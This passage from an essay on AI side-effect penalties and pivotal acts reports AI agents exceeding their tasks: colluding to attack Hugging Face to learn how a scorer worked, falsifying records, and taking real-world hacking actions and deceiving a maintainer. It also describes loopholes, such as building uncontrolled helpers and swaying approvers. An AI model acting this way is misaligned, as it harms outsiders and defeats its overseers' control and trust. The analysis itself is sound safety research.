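*R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. For each of the *N* other goals, *Q* measures how well the AI could achieve that goal afterwards if it tried. *λ* is the weight on the penalty.

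Suppose there are three other goals, and the AI could achieve them to the extent of 10, 6 and 2 if it waited, or 4, 6 and 5 if it acted. These differ by 6, 0 and 3, an average of 3, so with a *λ* of 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. The third goal adds to the penalty even though the AI has become better able to achieve it. Such gains are penalized deliberately, because a machine that acquires money, weapons or computers becomes more able to achieve nearly any goal. An AI that breaks useful equipment becomes less able to achieve other goals, whatever they are, so the builders needn't know which ones people care about.

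This worked in gridworlds, but real side effects are messier. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, described in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so an AI can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it. They called side effects a large and unsolved problem, and thought both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

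In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained AI players on four SafeLife tasks, rewarding them for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The researchers then measured the damage to green cells, which neither the reward nor the penalty explicitly included. The penalty was based on only one other goal, which a program generated from what the AI had seen while wandering at random.

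| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in an easy, static world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no instructions about green cells. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state protected the green cells better in two of the static tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, the AI with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward.

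The attainable-utility penalty still left between 28% and 75% of the damage, and Turner and colleagues measured this on the levels they had used for training. The damage tended to increase as they added levels. The AI could also make damaging mistakes before it learned to avoid them. When they raised the penalty's weight, *λ*, to 0.5, the AI became more cautious, and when they raised the weight further, the AI stopped moving.

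### What followed these experiments

Later researchers mostly found more problems. In 2020 Krakovna and others proposed rewarding an AI for staying able to do tasks it might be given later. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri examined this "future tasks" method and the two earlier measures, and concluded that none was ready for the real world. All three require the AI to explore before the penalty works, and it may do serious damage while exploring. The published formulas also assume that the AI can see the whole state of the world, and they require forecasts whose errors accumulate over time.

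Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that Armstrong found. Turner's penalty applies to changes in what the AI itself could achieve. If the AI builds a helper that it doesn't control, the helper can gain power without limit while the AI's own abilities hardly change. The AI might also persuade a human to be the helper. Relative reachability doesn't directly reward this, since it ignores gains in ability. But a powerful enough AI can do almost anything to the world and still keep its own options open.

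Naiff and Goel also worry that an AI might lower its measured impact by changing its own beliefs. The AI computes the penalty for its impact from its own model of the world, so the penalty is smaller if that model shows its actions to be harmless. They knew of little research on this.

### Why a pivotal act is the hardest case

These flaws might be tolerable in an AI with a small job, because its builders could make the penalty very strict. A pivotal act is supposed to change the future of the world, so a strict penalty prevents the act itself.

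Suppose the AI chooses whichever plan has the highest value of

score = task reward − *λ* × impact,

and that doing nothing scores 0. The task is worth 1, and the changes the operators want have an impact of 4. If *λ* is 0.3, a perfectly clean plan scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the AI does nothing. If *λ* is 0.2, the clean plan scores 0.2, so the AI is willing to act. But a plan with a further 0.9 of unwanted impact scores 1 − 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.02, and this also beats doing nothing.

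| *λ* | Score of the clean plan | Unwanted impact the AI will accept if it has no cleaner plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.20 | It does nothing |
| 0.24 | 0.04 | Up to 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Up to 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | Up to 6 |

The penalty is still useful at 0.2, because the AI prefers the clean plan if it has one that works. But suppose the clean plan succeeds only 80% of the time and changes the world by the same amount either way. Its expected score is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the AI chooses the plan with the side effects.

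Operators could start with a very high *λ* and lower it slowly until the AI acts. In this example, they would stop just under 0.25, where the AI tolerates hardly any unwanted impact. Naiff and Goel point out that this method assumes there is a setting at which the AI is both safe and useful. It also assumes that the operators would notice if they went past it, but the AI may foresee long-term harms that they don't.

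The method also gets less safe as the job gets bigger. If the operators set *λ* 20% below the point at which the AI first acts, the AI will accept unwanted impact of up to a quarter of the intended impact. That limit is 1 for a job with an intended impact of 4, but 100 for a job a hundred times larger, which is 25 times the intended impact of the smaller job. The same percentage error could therefore be disastrous when the AI is melting the world's GPUs, even if it hardly matters when the AI is making strawberries.

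If the operators penalised only the unwanted impact, the clean plan would incur no penalty and they could set *λ* as high as they liked, but they would have to tell the AI which later consequences belong to the task. If it paints the cars pink, people will notice, and that is fine. If it uses self-replicating machines to paint them, the machines may go on to eat the owners. Both are consequences of painting the cars, and they differ mainly in that people would mind the second, so the builders would again have to define "bad".

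### Whether side effects are simpler than human values

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that a limited task is easier to specify than the goal of doing what people want. A specification for putting a strawberry on a plate "without undesirable side effects" has to cover everything that people would object to. But what a given agent wants may be a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical description. If so, it might be easier to build an AI that works out what people want and pursues it than one that completes the strawberry task without doing anything people would regret.

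Yudkowsky replied that nobody has a description of what humans want that an AI could use. Builders would have to infer people's preferences about strange new outcomes from data gathered while the AI was still weak. A strong AI could also fool the people who rate its behaviour, or take them apart. He thinks this is much harder than training an AI to accept correction. Kosoy proposes having the AI infer people's preferences from what they were like before it was switched on, so that nothing it does to them afterwards changes what it infers. She concedes that the necessary definitions are hard, but thinks her mathematical framework supplies at least a first approximation.

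Another participant thought the deadline mattered more than which problem was harder. Even if Kosoy is right, nobody is likely to build an AI that carries out humanity's deepest wishes within a few years of the first AGI, whereas a limited task AI has at least some chance of working in time.

Naiff and Goel give a better reason to think that impact needs less information about values. People who disagree about whether an event is good often agree that it is large, and Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland a large event. Builders can also be cautious and count an effect as large if anyone considers it large. This caution only makes the AI less useful for everyday work, but it rules out a pivotal act, because almost everyone would consider the act itself enormous. Kosoy's objection is therefore strongest for pivotal acts, which are what Yudkowsky wanted a task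 AI for.

Someone in the same discussion proposed an approach that needs neither a measure of impact nor a theory of human values. The AI could think only about the contents of a small cube of space, where it would build, say, a brain scanner. A critic pointed out that ignoring the rest of the world doesn't protect it, since a machine building nanotechnology in a one-metre cube might release as much heat as a nuclear bomb. The proposer suggested keeping the AI only slightly superhuman, putting the cube in Antarctica and watching for dangerous waste. An AI that never thinks about people at least won't design its waste to escape their notice. But the proposer didn't know how anyone could learn to restrict an AI's thoughts in this way.

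### Asking people to approve the large effects

Operators might use a measure of impact to find a plan's large effects, even if it can't separate good effects from bad ones. The AI would list the predicted effects in order of size, and people would decide which to allow. For a cancer cure, they would accept that patients feel better, hospitals lose income and the population grows, but they would reject a plan that also kept the death rate constant.

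This is a more modest use of an impact measure, and probably the most promising. The AI no longer has to weigh the intended impact against its reward, which removes the dilemma over *λ*. The measure only has to detect every large effect the AI foresees.

The people who approve the plan's effects then become the weak point. If a plan has 1,000 significant effects, all harmful unless stopped, and people wrongly approve one in a thousand, there could be a 63% chance of at least one bad approval. In practice, far fewer effects would be harmful, but the operators of a pivotal act would also understand far fewer of the effects. An AI that carries out several tasks has a reason to influence what the operators approve, because each effect they allow makes its later work easier.

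In comments on Yudkowsky's list of problems, Christiano argued that an AI could learn most of what it needs to avoid large side effects. If people would reject a plan with huge side effects, they can train the AI to predict their judgement and avoid such plans. He thought researchers should start there and solve by hand only what turned out to be hard to learn. Naiff and Goel also suggest training on human ratings of impact. They describe ChatGPT's refusals as an early example, and note that users have found many ways around them.

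Modern AI agents rely heavily on learned restraint of this kind. In 2026 several of them did things far outside their tasks.

### AI agents that exceeded their tasks in 2026

The largest case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

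OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone to exploit a specific software flaw. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and more than half of these, about 700, joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was not part of their task. Those 700 were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had started.

Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible, because the flaw couldn't be exploited as the test required. OpenAI hadn't intended this. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program that scored the test worked, and the investigators could identify no separate goal. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

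Yudkowsky's mild optimiser would have stopped much sooner. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. They then spent days on ways to make the scorer accept it, because they believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

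The number of agents also makes Armstrong's problem of two AIs seem less far-fetched. If any one of the 700 agents had done nothing, the attack would probably have gone ahead in much the same way. A penalty that compared each agent's behaviour with its own inaction might therefore have penalised each of them very little for an attack they carried out together.

People need honest records to decide what to approve, and the agents put a lot of effort into falsifying theirs. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing some of the activity. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential information, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their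 conclusions.

#### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside that network.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
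|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went outside its task in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The 19 actions weren't independent, since a single agent took most of them in one sustained effort. In the most serious case, an agent tried to compromise a real open-source project and deceive the people who ran it, but a human maintainer stopped it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

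The conditions made such behaviour easier. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

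On the day AISI published its report, a second testing organisation disclosed further cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some of the hacking attempts the two organisations reported had succeeded.

AISI's security team noticed the activity only afterwards, so AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test. It is also checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. AISI saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and can't yet say how likely agents are to behave this way elsewhere.

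#### From hacking tests to larger tasks

These percentages are not estimates of how often an AI would go too far during a pivotal act. The tests rewarded hacking, and the testers had removed some of the usual safeguards. People planning a pivotal act would presumably give much more careful instructions and choose an AI they had trained for restraint. The tests also don't show how an AI with an explicit impact penalty would behave.

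The cause of the behaviour is more relevant than its frequency. AISI concluded that the agents went beyond their task in order to complete it, and that very hard tasks probably push models towards such methods. A pivotal act would be harder than anything in these tests, and the operators would want the AI to persist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to determine, among other things, whether the agent would have been willing to do something even worse in other circumstances. A pivotal act would put an AI in very different circumstances from those in which such incidents have occurred.

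AISI mainly recommends limiting in advance what an agent can reach, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent choosing to stay within its task. This is sensible for a hacking test, and would also suit an AI that designs a brain scanner and hands the plans to people. But it can't protect anyone from an AI whose job is to find and melt every GPU in the world, because that AI has to be able to reach everything.

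## How far the effects of very large interventions can be foreseen

An AI asked to melt every GPU and leave everything else alone could do exactly that, and the request could still have been a mistake. Some of those chips might be running hospital equipment, and governments might respond to the loss by going to war. An impact measure might not help, because it relies on the AI's own forecast of the consequences.

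In 1958, after farmers complained that sparrows ate grain, Mao Zedong's government ordered people across China to exterminate them, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats. People did as instructed. They smashed eggs, shot at birds with slingshots and banged pots to keep them from landing until they fell dead from exhaustion. Within two years they had killed about two billion sparrows. But sparrows also eat the insects that eat crops, and insects make up as much as 70–80% of a fledgling's diet.

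### The sparrows and the famine

The Great Famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the killing of sparrows contributed by comparing counties where sparrows had probably been common with counties where they had probably been rare. Because nobody counted the birds at the time, the researchers scored how well each county suits sparrows, using an ecological model that combines modern sightings with data on soil, altitude, temperature and rainfall. They took harvest figures for 610 rural counties from local archives published in the 1990s, when officials had less reason to falsify them.

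Before the campaign, a county's suitability for sparrows was unrelated to its harvests. Afterwards, rice yields fell a further 5.3% and wheat yields a further 8.7% for each standard deviation of extra suitability. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, increased more in the counties that suited sparrows. Frank and colleagues calculate that the loss of the sparrows accounts for 19.6% of the national fall in crop yields and nearly two million deaths, or between 4% and 12% of the famine's deaths.

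The campaign coincided with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for collective farming and rapid industrialisation, which also damaged harvests. The researchers controlled for factors including steel production, farm machinery and how well each county suited each crop. They had no systematic records of insect outbreaks, so the link from sparrows to insects to harvests is partly inferred. That link fits the pattern across crops, and a simulation of predators and prey gave losses of a similar size.

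The government made the losses worse because it believed its own forecast. It expected harvests to rise where people had killed the most sparrows, so it demanded more grain from those counties, but their harvests fell the most.

Biologists had warned about this. Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, then suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. Zhu wanted more research before anyone decided. So experts foresaw the direction of the effect, though they could hardly have predicted two million deaths, which also depended on how officials reacted. A company planning a pivotal act in secret would not hear from most outsiders who might give such a warning.

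### What turns a surprise into a catastrophe

Most plans have unexpected effects, and people usually notice and put them right. Five properties make that harder.

An intervention on a very large scale removes the means of repairing the harm it does. If one county kills its sparrows, birds fly in from the next county and other regions can send grain. If the whole country does it, few birds are left to return and little grain is left to send. The harm can therefore grow faster than the size of the intervention, and a trial in one county may look harmless.

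The **speed** of an effect matters relative to how long people take to notice it, agree on its cause and stop whatever is producing it. An effect that doubles every month will be 64 times as large after six months. In China, insects were spreading widely in 1959, but Mao didn't call off the killing of sparrows until March 1960.

People may be able to reverse an act without being able to reverse all its effects. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union to replace those it had killed, and rice and wheat yields gradually recovered, but the deaths from starvation could not be undone.

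Self-spreading acts continue without anyone's help. Classical biological control introduces natural enemies from a pest's region of origin, with the aim of establishing them permanently (Hajek, Hurley and Kenis, 2016). This saves the cost of releasing them again, but introduced insects keep breeding even if the people who brought them in change their minds. The machines in Yudkowsky's GPU example would also copy themselves.

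Planners can't rehearse a very large intervention at full scale, so they have to rely on theory. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that an act has less than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If trials were their only evidence, they would need about 300 independent ones without a disaster, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. An act such as melting all the world's GPUs can't be repeated 300 times. Small trials would reveal faults in the machines, but not how governments would react to the loss of every GPU.

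### Counting the harmless releases too

Famous disasters are a biased sample of interventions. Many people have heard of the cane toads that Australians imported to eat beetles, but few could name an insect that was imported to eat a weed and caused no trouble. Biological control, the use of one species to suppress another, is useful for estimating how often interventions go wrong because researchers have counted the releases as well as the failures.

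Suckling and Sforza, in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, found that over 99% of 512 species released to control weeds had no known significant harmful effect on other plants. Undark (2025) reports that biological control has helped to manage hundreds of invasive species, but also describes serious failures. The rosy wolfsnail, introduced to Hawaii in the 1950s, drove some native snails to extinction. Flies released against cabbage pests in New England also killed native silk moths.

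The 99% figure might be too favourable, because a species that dies out after release has little chance to do harm. Messing and Wright estimate that about one in three biological control attempts establishes a new natural enemy. If the same share applies to the 512 releases, five harmful species would be about 3% of those that survived.

Researchers may also have missed some harm. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a review of more than 425 papers. Fewer than 3% of them both had a design that could detect a decline in the weed and found a measurable effect of the insect. If researchers often can't tell what happened to the plant they wanted to kill, they could easily miss a decline in a rare plant that nobody was studying. Suckling and Sforza answer that major damage to another plant's population should be noticeable.

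The rate of known harm is low in large part because people choose agents with a narrow target. The worst early disasters involved animals that eat many kinds of prey, such as toads and mongooses, whereas a good insect for controlling weeds feeds on one plant or a few close relatives. Even then, screening catches only some problems. *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* (Van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) lists five kinds of side effect from releasing insects to control other insects. The most obvious is an attack on a native species, which researchers can test for by offering that species to the insect in quarantine. Competition for prey and other effects on the food web are much harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

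Most releases by careful specialists have apparently done little harm, so it would be wrong to assume that any large intervention will end like the sparrow campaign. But their rate of harm can't be used to estimate the risk of a pivotal act, because nobody has a record of several hundred attempts to change the course of history with a single act. A 1% chance of human extinction is also much harder to accept than a 1% chance of losing a native thistle.

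### A foreseen effect of unknown size

In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, lowered the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% to protect people's health. Ships' sulphur emissions fell by about 80%. This also removed some protection from global warming, because sulphate particles reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. Climate researchers had expected some warming, but they still disagree about how much the new limit has caused.

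Recent models estimate that the IMO2020 shipping regulations initially caused the planet to absorb an extra 0.07 to 0.15 watts per square metre. In the preprint *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026) suspect that the models agree so closely because they share a mistake. Most assume that 2.5% of the sulphur from ships turns into sulphate particles immediately, a figure from the early 2000s, and that these particles are fairly large. Measurements of real exhaust show many more small particles.

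Smith and colleagues ran pairs of ten-year simulations, one with the shipping emissions of 2019 and one with the lower emissions that followed. With the usual assumptions, the difference was 0.10 watts per square metre. With smaller particles it was 0.19 to 0.31, and it reached as much as 0.41 when more of the sulphur also started out as particles. The same mass of sulphur can produce 10 to 79 times as many particles, depending on their size, and clouds respond to the number of particles.

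Effects on temperature are even harder to establish. Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues estimate in *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions* (2025) that the rule may add up to 0.16 °C in individual years of this decade, with a range from −0.17 to 0.52 °C. Their result is consistent with no warming through 2040. According to Clean Air Fund's *Cutting shipping emissions and global warming*, the climate scientist James Hansen and others suggested in 2025 that the rule may have contributed to the exceptional heat of 2023 and 2024. Watson-Parris and colleagues think any effect was probably too small by then to distinguish from natural variation, and they expect the warming to peak around 2029.

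When ships switched to cleaner fuel, researchers knew what kind of side effect to look for, had satellite observations of the clouds, and could compare the years before and after. Six years later, their estimates of the initial push toward warming still differ by a factor of about four. This uncertainty is tolerable because the effect is fairly small and the particles from ship exhaust stay in the air for only days or weeks, so ships could restore the cooling by returning to dirtier fuel. The case also shows that a consensus can be misleading when everyone relies on the same assumption.

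### Eradications that worked

Some deliberate worldwide interventions have also had roughly the effects people intended. In 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle and ruined the people who depended on them, was declared eradicated in 2011.

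Both campaigns began with methods that had already been tested. Doctors had used smallpox vaccine since 1796 and knew that it caused roughly one or two deaths per million first vaccinations. The smallpox campaign also changed as its staff learned. The original strategy was to vaccinate nearly everyone, but during an outbreak in eastern Nigeria the American doctor William Foege didn't have enough vaccine. His team instead vaccinated people around each known case, and the outbreak stopped. Campaigns elsewhere then adopted the method.

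A programme in the 1960s and 1970s nearly eliminated rinderpest from Africa, but the disease came back after countries relaxed vaccination and surveillance. The people running the later programme learned from this failure and kept looking for the virus after visible cases had stopped.

Smallpox was also a narrow target, since it infected only people and no crop or animal depended on it. Governments agreed to take part and could stop vaccinating if they saw something going wrong. Not everyone consented, however, and some vaccinators in South Asia used force in the last years of the campaign.

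Smallpox eradication still had side effects. After routine vaccination stopped, fewer people were immune to mpox, a related disease, which has since spread more widely. In 1978 the smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. These harms were far smaller than the two million deaths a year that smallpox had caused.

Famous successes are also a biased sample. From 1955 to 1969, the WHO tried to eradicate malaria, again country by country and with governments' agreement. It failed, partly because mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides, but the failure mostly meant that an existing disease persisted. Testing a large plan, carrying it out in stages and getting consent don't guarantee that it will work, but they make failure easier to survive.

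The table compares smallpox vaccination with three acts discussed earlier.

| Act | How far it reaches at first | Does it spread by itself? | Can people undo it? | Can they rehearse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccination | One district at a time | No | They can stop at any point | Yes |
| Machines melt every GPU | The whole world | Yes | They can rebuild chips, but not reverse deaths or a war | Only the machines, not the world's reaction |
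| An AI designs a scanner to upload fifty researchers | Fifty people | No | They can stop the copies, but not what others have learned from them | Partly, on animals |
| States halt frontier training | The whole world, in stages | No | Yes, though research may be slow to restart | Partly, with short pauses |

Melting the GPUs is the worst act in the table on nearly every count. Uploading starts small, so the operators have more opportunity to notice a fault, but the copies run so fast that if the operators notice it one day late, 27 years will have passed for the copies.

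### How well AI predicts events

An AI capable of a pivotal act might foresee consequences that people would miss. AI forecasting has improved quickly. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest in forecasting real events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth.

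In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The institute last collected forecasts from these people in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to comparing improving AI systems with an old human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans to collect new human forecasts.

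Some of the skill also comes from other forecasters. When ForecastBench takes a question from a prediction market, it gives contestants the market's price, which sums up what many people believe. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had reliably beaten the price they received. People planning a pivotal act in secret would not have a market price to start from.

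An AI's great advantage over people in forecasting may be how much history it can search. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, argues that an AI can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. This advantage is smallest where history has no similar cases.

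### How well AI predicts the effects of interventions

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes three kinds of forecast. An ordinary forecast, such as one about an election, estimates whether an event will happen. A conditional forecast estimates how likely the event is if a second event happens. Someone planning an intervention needs a causal forecast, which estimates what difference the second event makes to the first.

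The effects of an intervention are easy to confuse with the circumstances that lead to it. If governments are most likely to halt AI research after a terrible accident, a good forecaster will expect the years after a halt to be troubled, even if halts make them safer. Astral Codex Ten suggests separating the two by forecasting many combinations of conditions, which is far too laborious for people but easy for an AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted think it still trails the best human forecasters.

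The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. In the real world they see only one outcome, so nobody can properly score a causal forecast about a pivotal act, even after the act is over.

Randomised experiments come closest to rerunning events without an intervention, because a control group shows what would have happened. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked the models to predict the effects. She used only results first published after each model's training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web.

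The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of a group by about two percentile points. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out harder to predict.

Language models predict the results of new experiments fairly well, whether or not this is real causal reasoning. Their success counts against a strong claim in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), which concludes that a language model trained on passive data can only imitate causal reasoning. The paper draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that questions about interventions can't be answered from observations without extra assumptions about causes. But the text a model learns from includes reports of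 thousands of experiments, so the model can learn what happened when people intervened.

The experiments differ most from a pivotal act in the ways that matter. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt first selected, 37 used randomised designs, which typically change something for some people while the rest of society carries on. A pivotal act changes conditions for everyone, so it has no control group. Astra's mean error was also almost twice its median because a few forecasts were far off, and Vivalt found that a few unusual papers drove the overall error. A charity choosing between a hundred small programmes can tolerate a few large errors because it can average them out, which a group planning one enormous act can't do.

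AI systems may be particularly weak at predicting social reactions. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested an AI system on 276 experiments. It predicted 78% correctly, but experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas could be much harder to predict. A pivotal act would raise all of these issues at once, and people would react to who had acted and why, as well as to the physical results.

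#### Choosing the plan that looks best

Unlike someone forecasting elections, a planner who picks the plan with the best forecast will also tend to overestimate its value. Suppose an AI compares 100 plans that are in fact equally good, and each forecast of a plan's value contains an independent random error. The highest forecast will, on average, be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of that error. With ten plans the overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. It resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that one planner makes all the estimates.

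The planner can correct for the curse by lowering its most favorable forecasts, but only if it knows how large its errors usually are. Vivalt could measure such errors because the studies reported results. An AI comparing acts that nobody has tried has no results to check its forecasts against, and a more inventive AI makes the problem worse by proposing more plans.

Forecasts about AI have a poor record. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Good forecasters usually start with past frequencies and adjust them slightly, which may work badly in a field where records are repeatedly broken. Some experts instead attribute the underestimates to one long run of bad luck, because different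 AI abilities tend to rise together. Anyone planning a pivotal act needs to know what rival AI projects will be able to do, and forecasters have recently done worst at predicting AI abilities.

### Whether doing nothing is safer

People who favour a decisive act reply that doing nothing also has unknown effects. If nobody intervenes, companies will keep building more capable AI. This process is fast and worldwide, nobody has rehearsed it, and it partly spreads by itself, since anyone can copy an open model. It could also end in a takeover by a misaligned AI, which would be irreversible. On this view, the present course would fail the standard that critics apply when they worry about the side effects of a pivotal act.

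The reply is right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour inaction. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, *s* the chance that the act itself causes one, and *r* the chance that one still happens after an act that goes well. Acting is safer when

*s* < (*q* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

If *q* is 50% and *r* is 10%, the act is safer if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 44%. If *q* is 10% and *r* is 5%, the limit is about 5%. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near certainty of disaster can therefore accept a much higher risk of terrible side effects than someone who thinks the danger is moderate.

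But *q* is also a forecast about something that has never happened. Anyone who thinks nobody can predict the effects of melting the world's GPUs should be similarly cautious about giving a precise chance of doom. Nor can someone who is confident about doom dismiss all forecasts of side effects as guesswork. The record of underestimating AI progress suggests that powerful AI may arrive sooner than forecasters expect, but it doesn't show how likely that AI is to kill everyone.

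The comparison also leaves out every option between a single drastic act and doing nothing. A government can require inspections or pause the largest training runs, watch what happens, and change course. If such a step lowers *q* almost as much as the drastic act would, with a much smaller *s*, the danger of doing nothing is not a reason to choose the drastic act.

Defenders of the act will say that there isn't time to test it first. The intensified smallpox campaign took 13 years from its start to WHO's declaration of eradication, even with a vaccine that doctors had used since the eighteenth century. If Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years is right, a group that waits until it has AGI will have to act on an untested forecast or not act at all. Measures that people can test and reverse are therefore more valuable before anyone has AGI, while there is still time to learn from them.

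## Which AI-driven research to stop or restrict, and on what grounds

Limiting research is one measure people can adopt before anyone has AGI, and they can do it in three ways. They can stop a line of research entirely. They can restrict who does it and how, for example by licensing laboratories or forbidding an AI to run experiments unsupervised. Or they can allow the research but forbid anyone to use the result.

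Suppose an AI proposes a microbe that eats plastic waste in the sea and multiplies until the waste is gone. If people stop the research, nobody makes the microbe. If they restrict the research, a few laboratories make the microbe in sealed tanks, and the AI may design its genes but not order the DNA. If they forbid only putting the microbe in the sea, any laboratory may develop it.

### Where the harm would begin

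A ban on using a research result works best when its use would have to be deliberate, prolonged and visible to others. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, meets all three conditions. Particles in the stratosphere fall out within a year or two, so keeping the planet cool would require sending up aircraft year after year. Other states would see the aircraft and could object.

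Restrictions suit research whose main danger is an accident, because they limit the number of places where one can happen. If each laboratory has a 0.1% chance of a leak each year, ten laboratories have about a 10% chance of at least one leak over ten years, and a hundred have about a 63% chance.

Stopping the research is right when its result could do worldwide harm without anyone using it. The microbe spreads by itself, so a leak from a tank would have the same effect as a deliberate release, and the microbe might then eat fishing nets and the insulation on undersea cables. Stopping also makes sense when anyone who learns of a result can copy it cheaply and do great harm with it. A worldwide effect alone isn't enough reason to stop, as geoengineering shows. It matters more whether people could still prevent the effect once the result exists.

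AI-driven research is harder to oversee because it shortens the time between an idea and a working result. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues assigned to alignment research tried about 150 methods per problem within 48 hours. A committee that meets once a month can't approve each step at that speed, so it has to decide in advance what the AI may build and what it may connect to.

### What a year's delay is worth

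Suppose that an intervention is worth 1 if it goes well and −100 if it goes badly, and that it has a 2% chance of going badly. Acting now is worth

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02.

If the planners wait a year, they can run a test that catches 90% of harms, but the delay costs them a tenth of the benefit. They abandon the intervention if the test finds a fault, so the chance of harm falls to 0.2%. Assuming the test never rejects a good intervention, waiting is worth

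0.98 × 0.9 − 0.002 × 100 = 0.68.

Now suppose that a more careless rival might carry out its own version during that year. The rival has a 5% chance of causing harm, so its act is worth −4.05. The planners can forestall the rival by acting now. If *p* is the probability that the rival will act while they wait, waiting is better when

0.68 × (1 − *p*) − 4.05 × *p* > −1.02,

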